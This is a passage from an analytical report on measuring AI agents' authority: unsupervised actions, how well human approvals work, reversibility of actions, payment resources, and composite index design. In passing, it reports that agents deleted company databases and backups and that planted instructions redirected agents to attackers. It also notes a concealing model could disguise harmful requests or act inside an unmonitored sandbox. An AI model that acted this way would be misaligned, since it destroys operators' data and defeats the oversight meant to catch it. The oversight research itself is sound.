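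*U* doesn't count an automated check as supervision, so a company that replaced its human reviewers with one would raise its *U*, even though it might well become safer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%. The higher *U* is right for a measure of authority, because AI systems would be making decisions that people used to make, but it would mislead anyone who read *U* as a measure of danger. Automated review also has gaps. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewing agent doesn't monitor.

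Human checks seem to have remained more common outside coding tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Some companies may also be becoming more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Practice can hardly have changed that much in a month, so the drop probably reflects revised plans or a different set of respondents.

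### Less supervision or a different kind

Anthropic interprets its February results as evidence that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people accept this argument, but the argument is reasonable, because an alert person watching an agent may well prevent more harm than a bored one clicking "approve". Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

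The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic counts them per turn, and interruptions per action can fall at the same time if turns contain more actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically sets off five actions and an expert's twelve. If those numbers held for new and experienced users, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. The comparison is rough, since "expert" in that study means someone who knows the task well, not someone who has used Claude Code for a long time.

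Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers similarly said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

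It is also unclear whether the people who stopped approving are the ones who started watching, because both trends are averages across users with similar experience. In addition, the most experienced users were unusually heavy users. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

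Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who grant more autonomy compensate in other ways, and found none. Granting more autonomy was associated with approving more without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. This counts against the idea that experienced users are just as careful in other ways. But the comparisons don't cover live monitoring, which Anthropic's interpretation depends on.

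Experienced users most likely supervise both differently and less. An index could reflect both changes by reporting *U* together with the share of unsupervised actions that happened while somebody was watching. Logs would supply *U*, but the second figure would be much harder to obtain because an open window doesn't prove that anyone is looking at it.

### How much an approval is worth

So far, *U* has counted every approval as a real review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approvals often aren't real reviews, and that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Another is that operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are less prepared when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony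 of automation in 1983.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people review an agent's code. It gave 36 participants programming tasks and an agent that sometimes introduced a defect which the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Seeing a visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, which is a very small sample.

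Participants in that experiment were trying to check the code, whereas 64% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

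The requests are part of the problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Longer explanations don't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people shown a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

A second formula can allow for imperfect review. If *q* is the share of errors that reviewers catch among the actions they see, errors get through at the same rate as if the agent took

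*E* = *n*(1 − *rq*)

actions an hour with no review at all. Take a hypothetical agent that performs 500 actions an hour, with Anthropic's 73% as the share reviewed. Reviewers see 365 actions, which leaves 135 unsupervised. If they catch only half of the errors they see, *E* is 135 + 182.5 = 317.5, more than twice the unsupervised count. With the 39% from the programming experiment, *E* is 356. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers, it is 450, and the review achieves very little.

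The formula assumes that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed actions, so a company that sends its riskiest actions to reviewers will do better than *E* suggests. To estimate *q*, a company could plant fake dangerous requests among real ones, as Anthropic did. It could repeat the test at different workloads, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the fakes as their sessions went on.

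Workload is a serious problem in this example, since 365 reviews an hour is one every ten seconds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends five actions a day to a human with one that sends five hundred. The second system's routine requests use up attention that the dangerous request will need, although most people think this system is safer. Suppose a careful reviewer reads only 60 of the 500 actions and catches 90% of the errors in them, while a hurried one skims 365 and catches 13.6%. Their values of *E* are almost the same, at 446 and 450. But *U* is 440 for the careful reviewer and 135 for the hurried one, so a company could improve its score on an index based on *U* alone by asking its reviewer to skim.

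## Whether its actions can be undone

Reversibility depends on how much of an action's effect someone can undo, how much that costs, and how long it takes. An action can be easy to undo by one of these measures and hard by another. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a deletion in which the backup also failed. The editors could redo the work, but it had taken months and they had only weeks.

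Five common cases show how the three parts come apart:

| Action | How much someone can undo | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | A wrong date, with a correction, but not a disclosure | Low | Minutes |
| Deleted database with a day-old backup | Everything except the last day's changes | Staff time and lost business | Hours or days |
| Card payment | Often the whole sum, through a refund or a dispute | Fees and paperwork | Days to months |
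| Cryptocurrency transfer | Nothing, unless the recipient sends it back | Up to the whole sum | No limit |
| Disclosed secret | The harm from a leaked password, by replacing it, but not from a leaked diagnosis | Low for a password | Only until someone uses it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, whoever is responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. All five actions fail at least one condition. The backup has no record of the last day. Both kinds of payment leave excellent records, but the payer needs the merchant, the bank or the recipient to return the money. The email and the secret have already reached an outsider.

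Researchers disagree about whether sending an email can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as compensable, meaning that nothing exactly reverses it but a further step, such as a correction, can leave things in an acceptable state. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The right class depends on the email, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the sending of a salary list to a customer. The agent sends both emails with the same tool, so a single label for the tool will be wrong for one of them.

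A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the agent can't delete the backup too. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup, and reports that the agent also deleted its backups. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). Reversibility therefore depends partly on breadth of access. Permission to delete backups adds only one system to an agent's breadth, but it makes the agent's mistakes in every other system harder to repair.

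### Relative reachability

Some of the theory comes from attempts to stop agents causing needless damage while they pursue a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the world as a set *S* of possible states. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. They then compare *s*, the state after the agent has acted, with a baseline *s′*, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

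*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

*d* is the average loss of reachability over all states *x*. Suppose there are ten states, all fully reachable if the agent does nothing. An action that puts one of them out of reach scores 0.1, and one that puts eight out of reach scores 0.8.

An older measure penalized the agent based only on whether it could return to the baseline. Any irreversible action received the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one of a hundred vases had no incentive to avoid breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a small simulated room where the agent had to push a box out of its way. No push was fully reversible, but pushing the box into a corner made more states unreachable. Agents trained with relative reachability took a longer route that kept the box out of the corner, while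 agents trained with the older measure did not.

The choice of baseline also matters. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent penalised for departures from the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the agent was instead penalised for departures from what would have happened if it had done nothing, it left the dish alone, because the customer eating it no longer counted as a departure.

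Relative reachability can account for the number of steps a return takes, but not for the steps' other costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds these costs by defining reversibility as whether an agent can undo an action within a budget. In its example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order means getting back to a cart with the item in it. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it (10), search for it again (1) and add it again (1), for a total of 12 at best. The worst case has no upper limit, because the item may sell out any number of times while the agent is adding it, and each time the agent must search again. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking any action without an acceptable worst-case bound.

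### Learning which actions are reversible

Other researchers have tried to estimate reversibility from experience. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a function that rises when an agent makes a change it can't easily reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a model to put events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, as when a glass is whole and then broken, something irreversible probably happened between them. Learning from experience is useful because agents usually lack a good enough model of their surroundings to work out reversibility directly, according to Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

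### What a real deployment lacks

A company would struggle to use any of these definitions. To calculate relative reachability exactly, it would need a list of every possible state, a figure for how reachable each state is from every other, and a simulator to show what would have happened without the agent. A system with forty on-off settings has more than a trillion states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical outside very simple worlds and suggest using a representative set of states. Someone would have to choose those states and also weight them, because the basic formula counts losing the payroll and losing the canteen menu as equally bad. Budgets for undoing actions require a list of every outcome and its cost.

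Learning from experience removes the need for the lists, but a company can't let an agent delete its database repeatedly to see what happens. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that methods based on the order of events look at a fixed window of time, so they miss ways of undoing an action that take longer. A model that uses a one-hour window would classify a payment as irreversible if the refund took sixty days. Logs can also make an action look reversible when it isn't. When a sender deletes an email, the mailbox returns to its earlier state, but the recipient still knows what the email said.

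Testing particular ways of undoing actions is more practical. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Plain text came back in the Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A company could run similar drills on a copy of its own systems and record how much it recovered, how long that took and what it cost. It would have to repeat the drills when the systems changed.

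### Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, based on Claude's judgement instead of tests. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls sampled from a larger volume of traffic. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks will have none and others will have several.

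The percentage also depends heavily on what else is in the sample. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times has far more weight than one that sends a single contract. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. Calls that only read data also lower the percentage without making anything easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues propose a "reversibility ratio" with the same fault. It is the share of a task's tools that only read or are exactly reversible. An agent with one tool for reading and one for making payments scores 0.5. Adding eight more reading tools raises the score to 0.9, although the payments are as hard to reverse as before.

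Irreversible actions account for a much larger share of tools than of calls. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 published tools with help from AI and classed 115 as irreversible, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. These labels are drafts. One of the researchers rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft label on only 75. When he disagreed, he usually chose a more severe label. Even so, the gap between 21% of tools and 0.8% of calls suggests that agents often have irreversible tools but seldom use them. The share of tools is closer to a measure of granted authority, and the share of calls is closer to a measure of exercised authority.

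The 0.8% estimate could be too high or too low. Because Anthropic couldn't join the calls into sessions, it would have missed irreversible changes that took several steps. Claude also had little way to tell whether a company had a working backup. But some of the calls were probably tests with no real effects. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, so the estimate would fall if emails counted as compensable.

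The useful number for an index would be how many irreversible actions nobody reviewed first. Anthropic reports the share of irreversible calls and the share with human involvement separately, so these figures don't show how much the two overlap. At the reported rate of irreversible calls, an agent that takes 500 actions an hour would take only about four irreversible ones, which a careful reviewer could easily check, provided the company can identify them in advance.

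### When reversible steps add up

Scoring actions one at a time misses their combined effect. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a reversibility score between 0 and 1, using relationships between tools written by hand, and gives a sequence the score of its least reversible step. This rightly prevents twenty harmless steps from hiding one irreversible payment, but it also gives 50,000 small changes the same score as one. If a clerk needs two minutes to correct a customer record, correcting 50,000 takes about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work, and a company might reasonably leave the errors uncorrected.

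Steps, like permissions, can combine to do harm that none of them does alone. An agent that reads a customer's file and then opens a web address containing the customer's details irreversibly discloses those details to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded test runs in which planted instructions had led an agent to act for an attacker. A rule requiring approval for any action that writes data would have held 18 of the harmful actions for review. A rule that also treated web access as a possible disclosure once the agent had read data would have held all 29. It added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced in 1,209 ordinary runs.

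An agent's action becomes harder to undo as other people build on it. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they removed the agent's mistake but also erased edits that someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve conflicts on the same line. Undoing is harder still when an agent relies on its own stored memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that few can reverse the decisions that followed from a false memory, partly because they don't record which decisions depended on it. Even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

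People may also come to depend on the agent itself, which makes the deployment harder to reverse. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its accounts, and over two years it doesn't replace the clerks who leave and its suppliers come to expect same-day payment. The company can still revoke the agent's login in a minute, and it could reverse any one of these changes by hiring a clerk or renegotiating with a supplier. But reversing all of them might take months, and the remaining staff would be out of practice.

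Relative reachability could in principle register this loss, since a state in which the company pays its bills by hand has become harder to reach. But dependence distorts the baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the measure doesn't penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. Once a company depends on its accounts agent, doing nothing means leaving suppliers unpaid, and many of the agent's mistakes will look minor by comparison.

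### Reversibility and standing permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, uses reversibility to help decide how long an agent should hold a permission. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse and low in criticality (failure would do little damage), the agent can keep a standing permission between tasks. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task requires it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. After a failure, the system may automatically hand a reversible task to another agent, but it must stop or call a human if the task is irreversible and critical.

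This is more sensible than refusing everything that is hard to undo. Kang and colleagues tried a refusal rule with six models on simulated customer service tasks in three industries. Average performance improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations, and the stronger models often did worse. Some legitimate requests require an action that is hard to reverse.

The proposal is less clear about actions that are irreversible but individually unimportant, such as routine emails to customers. One email hardly justifies an approval request, but a standing permission might let the agent send 100,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recognises that permissions have a combined effect, and recommends writing the rules as code so that an organisation can check them before deployment. Such a check could limit the number of emails, or find an agent that can both read customer files and open any web page. It would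 help much less with dependence, which develops through hiring and habits that don't appear in the permission settings.

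## The money, computing power and people it can direct

Companies cap the money an agent can spend more often than the number of emails it can send. Money is the easiest to count of the resources an agent can control, but a company has to be careful about which money it counts.

Suppose the accounts agent can see a balance of $2 million in the company's bank account, though seeing the balance doesn't let it move any of the money. Its granted authority lets it pay invoices below $10,000. Because it can edit suppliers' bank details, it could also redirect the $600,000 that staff pay out by hand each week. That flow is within its attainable authority, and no spending limit applies to it, because staff make the payments themselves. The company can lower the $10,000 limit in its payment settings, but it can protect the staff payments only by controlling who edits the bank details.

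An agent can spend a lot of money without owning any. *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) cautions against assuming that corporate agents will need their own money. A list of agents' balances would therefore show zero for an agent with a company card. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a different arrangement for cryptocurrency payments, in which developers load an agent's wallet with stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar). The agent can then spend up to that balance without asking anyone to approve each purchase.

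The amount is also only part of what a company authorises. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller, it stays within the card's limit but exceeds its purchasing authority. An agent that can spend a thousand dollars with any seller controls a larger resource than one that can spend the same amount only with a known supplier.

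### A limit that misleads

Suppose an agent may spend at most $50 per payment, with no daily cap, and can make 200 payments an hour. It can spend $10,000 an hour, or $240,000 a day. Another agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment but no more than $5,000 a day. Its limit per payment is 100 times higher, yet the first agent can spend 48 times as much in a day.

As an illustration, the most an agent can spend in *T* hours is

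min(*B*, *C*, *L·p·T*),

where *B* is the money available, *C* is any cap for the period, *L* is the limit per payment and *p* is the number of payments it can make per hour. Without a cap, the balance may be what finally stops the agent. If the account held $60,000, the first agent could empty it in six hours.

*p* should be the fastest rate the payment system will accept, which may be far above the rate in the logs. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* discusses agents that transact thousands of times an hour. At 2,000 payments an hour, the $50 limit on each payment would let an agent spend $100,000 an hour.

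Existing controls may not catch this kind of spending. In one survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. Staff can't make 200 confirming calls an hour, so a company that wants an agent to pay at that speed has to drop the rule or exempt small sums. In another survey, 61% of firms kept real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments, and a $50 payment might never trigger one. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, argues that controls built for human payments miss agents' cryptocurrency payments because these fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number.

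A cap on total spending is a better control if the agent can't renew it. In the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, an agent can authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and then make many tiny payments against it, according to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*. If the agent can open another session whenever the money runs out, the limit restricts very little. Wallets can also be refilled. Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, found that about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. A wallet's balance on one day can therefore be much less than its agent will spend in a month.

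Payment networks and regulators don't appear to publish the limits that companies set for their agents, so nobody outside those companies can say what a typical *L* or *C* is.

### Payment tools and money moved

The public evidence on agents' access to money comes largely from counts of published tools. Stein reports that in the AI Security Institute's census of MCP servers, the number able to execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026, with many built for cryptocurrency. The full paper counts 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Some of the difference between the January and February 2026 figures may come from a revised count, since the two sources also differ on January 2025. By the full paper's count, the number of these servers grew about 34-fold, close to the 36-fold growth in all public tools over the same period, so the increase doesn't show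 that developers were especially keen to let agents make payments.

Stein had a language model grade each server from 0 to 4. Servers at grade 1 only show payment information, and those at grade 2 create a request or link for someone else to pay. Servers at grade 3 pay through a company such as PayPal, while those at grade 4 pay directly, as in a blockchain transfer. Human checkers agreed with the model 83% of the time. The paper describes the 1,578 as servers that can execute payments, but its chart caption describes them as having "any tools for payments", so the total may include some at the lower grades.

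The count also leaves out servers that agents could use to make payments but that weren't built for that purpose. For example, the grading instructions give a 0 to a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer, even though the agent could use it to run a payment program. General-purpose tools are as hard to count here as they were for breadth of access.

Published tools don't show how much money has moved. The best public records of that concern x402, a protocol introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in May 2025 that lets software pay for an online service as part of requesting it. According to the Chainalysis figures in Grigera Naón, the running total of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain Coinbase developed, rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. The same figures show that over 87% of these payments were for less than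 ten cents. Visa and the data company Artemis removed test payments and sham trades, and counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026. Visa calls the average payment a fraction of a cent, but these totals give an average of about 14 cents.

An x402 payment doesn't have to come from an AI agent, because a scheduled script leaves the same record on a blockchain. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 transactions on three blockchains, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, to which Hodge applied two tests for agents. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have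 paid more than one seller. Of the remaining money, 7.5% (roughly $1.9 million) passed the looser test and 0.6% (roughly $154,000) passed the stricter one.

Even the upper figure could be too low, because both tests treat a payer that repeats one price as a script. They would both exclude an agent that buys the same weather forecast every hour. Still, among almost 200 million transactions, Hodge found less than $2 million in spending that looked like it came from agents, which is a good reason not to measure resources by the number of payments. The hypothetical agent with the $50 limit could spend Hodge's lower estimate in under sixteen hours.

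Spending on x402 is also concentrated. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets account for roughly 90% of it. An average per wallet would therefore give a regulator little information about the wallets that do most of the spending.

These records exclude purchases that agents make with ordinary cards, such as flights, which are usually larger. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double within months. Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) found that AI-driven commerce volume was still low, although payments between businesses showed promise. The number of partners is better evidence of how many agents will soon be able to pay than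 of how much they spend now.

### Computing power, equipment, people and other agents

Each of the other resources has a natural unit, and each unit omits something important:

| Resource | Possible unit | What the unit omits |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars a day | Who may receive it |
| Computing power | Processor-hours | What the agent runs on it |
| Equipment | Machine-hours | What the machine can damage |
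| People | Hours of work | Whether they would comply |
| Other agents | Number of agents | Their own access and budgets |

Dollars are the obvious common unit, and they work tolerably for computing power, which agents already buy. But an agent can use the same processor-hours to sort photographs or to run a hundred copies of itself, which would multiply the number of actions it takes. Market prices can be a very poor measure of the authority that equipment gives an agent. A company might rent a crane and a printing press for the same hourly fee, although only the crane can drop a steel beam on someone. If the index priced the possible loss instead of the rental, it would measure exposure, which is a way of combining all the components.

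Some agents already have tools to direct these resources. Stein uses a classification of action tools that covers robotic arms, laboratory equipment, phone calls and work with other agents. The public servers include one for steering drones and another, used mainly in Asia, for configuring delegation to AI agents.

People are harder to count than money or computing power because they can refuse. An agent that assigns jobs to 100 warehouse workers directs about 800 hours of work a day, as long as the jobs look ordinary. If it told them to load the stock into an unmarked van, some would probably call a manager. An agent can also benefit from permissions that other people hold. If it can't reset passwords, it may be able to get one reset by politely asking the help desk, much as Bob gets the password file from Alice in Miller and Shapiro's example.

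When an AI system directs other agents, the main danger is counting the same money more than once. Suppose a managing agent has a budget of $5,000 and directs ten agents that may each spend $1,000 of it. The eleven limits add up to $15,000, but the agents can spend only $5,000 between them. The inventory should record each budget once, where it originates, and list who can draw on it. Computing power that an agent buys from a listed budget should not be counted again.

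### Overlap with access and rate

One payment tool can raise an agent's score on several components. Under the illustrative formula for breadth, the bank account counts as a system the agent can change. Each payment made without prior review adds to *U*, the number of unsupervised actions per hour, and the money adds to the agent's resources.

Some of this is legitimate, since access, speed and money are different things, but an index counts speed twice if it multiplies speed by a resource figure that already includes it. If the agent makes 200 payments of $50 an hour and nobody reviews them, *U* is 200 and its resources are $10,000 an hour. Multiplying the two gives a score of 2 million. If the agent became twice as fast, *U* would be 400 and its resources would be $20,000 an hour, so its score would quadruple to 8 million even though it could spend only twice as much.

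A company could avoid this by recording only the $50 limit under resources and counting the speed only in *U*, but then a daily cap would have no effect on the score. It seems better to record the most the agent can spend in a day and leave payments out of *U*.

### Measuring control over the future

Two theoretical measures avoid the problem of units by ignoring what the resources are and looking at what an agent can bring about with them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the earlier one, empowerment, in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

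*empowerment*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *O′* | *s*).

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* is the agent's action or series of actions, and *O′* is what it observes afterwards. *I*, the mutual information, is how much you learn about *A* by knowing *O′*, or the reverse, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent that can pay any one of eight suppliers, and sees which one it paid, has 3 bits of empowerment.

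POWER, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the average value an agent could attain across many possible goals:

*POWER*(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · average over *R* of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R* is a goal, which assigns a reward to every situation. *V\** is the greatest total reward the agent could collect under that goal, starting from *s*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the reward for its present situation whatever it does, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose the agent makes one permanent choice among *n* outcomes, and each goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1. Its POWER is then *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.89 with eight suppliers to choose from. If someone has switched the agent off, only one outcome remains, so the agent's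 POWER falls to 0.5 and its empowerment to zero.

Both measures would avoid double counting. If the company gave its agent a second tool for paying the same eight suppliers, neither number would change, because the agent could not do anything new.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment from records of what agents did in text-based environments. Its measure, effective empowerment, replaces the maximum with an average over the situations the agent meets while behaving as it normally does. This makes the measure possible to compute from records, but it also changes what is being measured. An agent that could control a bank but only ever checks the exchange rate would have high empowerment in the original sense and low effective empowerment. The paper presents effective empowerment as a proxy for capability, on the grounds that an agent with more influence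 over events will do better on average across many tasks.

Neither empowerment nor POWER can yet replace an inventory, mostly because they count options without regard to their importance. An agent that can choose among 1,000 wordings for a greeting has about 10 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.999, while one that can open or shut the valve on a city's gas supply has 1 bit and a POWER of 0.67. Similarly, if an agent may pay one supplier any whole number of dollars, raising its limit from $1,000 to $1 million only doubles its empowerment, from about 10 bits to 20. A company could correct POWER by choosing goals that give more weight to the gas supply, but it would first have to make an inventory of what the agent controls and decide how much each item matters.

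Original empowerment also misses effects the agent never observes, such as what a stranger does with a leaked file. Both measures, like relative reachability, need a model of what each action leads to, which few companies have.

Effective empowerment may still be useful alongside an inventory, because it can change when a company replaces the model without changing the permissions. A rise could mean that the new model has found a route to money or people that the inventory omits, or only that it uses the listed routes better.

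## Ways of combining the components into one number

A company that has measured an agent's access, unsupervised actions, reversibility and resources has four figures in different units. Turning them into one number involves scaling, weighting and aggregation (the arithmetic that joins the weighted scores). The usual guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook is about indices that rank countries, but the same steps apply to agents.

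Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has scored three agents from 0 to 1 on each component. A higher score always means more authority, so reversibility becomes irreversibility:

| | Access | Irreversibility | Resources | Unsupervised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document indexer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Payments agent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Coding agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

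The plain average of the four scores is 0.50 for the indexer, the payments agent and the coding agent. The indexer reads almost every file in the company and works all night with nobody checking, but it can only write to a search index that staff could rebuild by morning. The payments agent has access to few systems and a clerk reviews most of its work, but money it sends is hard to get back. The coding agent is in the middle on all four scores.

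### Putting the components on one scale

The simplest way to scale a component is to rank the agents on it. This prevents one extreme agent from distorting the scores, but it discards levels. If every agent's budget doubled, an index built on ranks would not show the growth. Bands such as low, medium and high also lose information, and the OECD warns that they make it difficult to follow increases over time. Standardised scores, which show how far each agent is from the average, preserve the distances between agents but give extreme agents a larger effect on the index.

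Min-max scaling is usually a better choice for tracking. It places each value between a minimum and a maximum:

*score* = (*x* − *min*)/(*max* − *min*).

The ranking can also depend on how the company scales the spending limits. Suppose the payments agent can spend $4,000 a day, the coding agent $1,000 and the indexer $4, and the company sets the scale to run from $1 to $1 million. On a linear scale, the payments agent scores 0.004. If the company takes logarithms first, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount, the payments agent scores 0.6, the coding agent 0.5 and the indexer 0.1, as in the table. With the linear scale and no other change, the averages would be 0.48 for the indexer, 0.38 for the coding agent and 0.35 for the payments agent, so the agent that can lose the most money would rank last.

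The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' progress, also uses the logarithm of income, because extra income matters less to a country the more it already has (Our World in Data, *Human Development Index*, 2026). The second million dollars an agent loses hurts the company at least as much as the first, so this reason doesn't apply to agents. Logarithms help tell small agents apart, but they would badly understate the growth of large ones.

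Scores also depend on the minimum and maximum chosen for each component. The UN Development Programme's *Technical Notes* (2025) describes the fixed limits in its Human Development Index as "natural zeros" and "aspirational targets". Authority has natural zeros, such as a budget of zero, but no obvious target. If the company used its most powerful agent as the maximum and then deployed one that could spend $10 million a day, the payments agent's resource score would fall from 0.60 to 0.51 although nothing about it had changed. A fixed maximum prevents this, but agents may eventually exceed it. If the company then caps their scores at 1, the index will stop recording growth among the most powerful agents.

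### Multiplying ranks

Risk managers often multiply two ratings. Suppose a company rates each agent's possible impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy on a five-rank scale. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2 scores 20. Another with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 scores 24, so it appears to be the greater concern.

The five ranks only put the levels in order. An agent at rank 4 is not necessarily twice as autonomous as one at rank 2, so the company could equally well number the levels 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The first agent's autonomy would then be 5 and the second's would be 7. Their products would become 50 and 42, making the first agent the greater concern even though neither agent had changed.

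Adding ranks has the same weakness. With the original numbers the sums are 12 and 10, but if the company numbers the ranks 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the sums become 12 and 15. This objection applies to any published score for agents that multiplies or adds ranks. One agent places above another under every renumbering only if it is at least as high on both ratings and higher on one.

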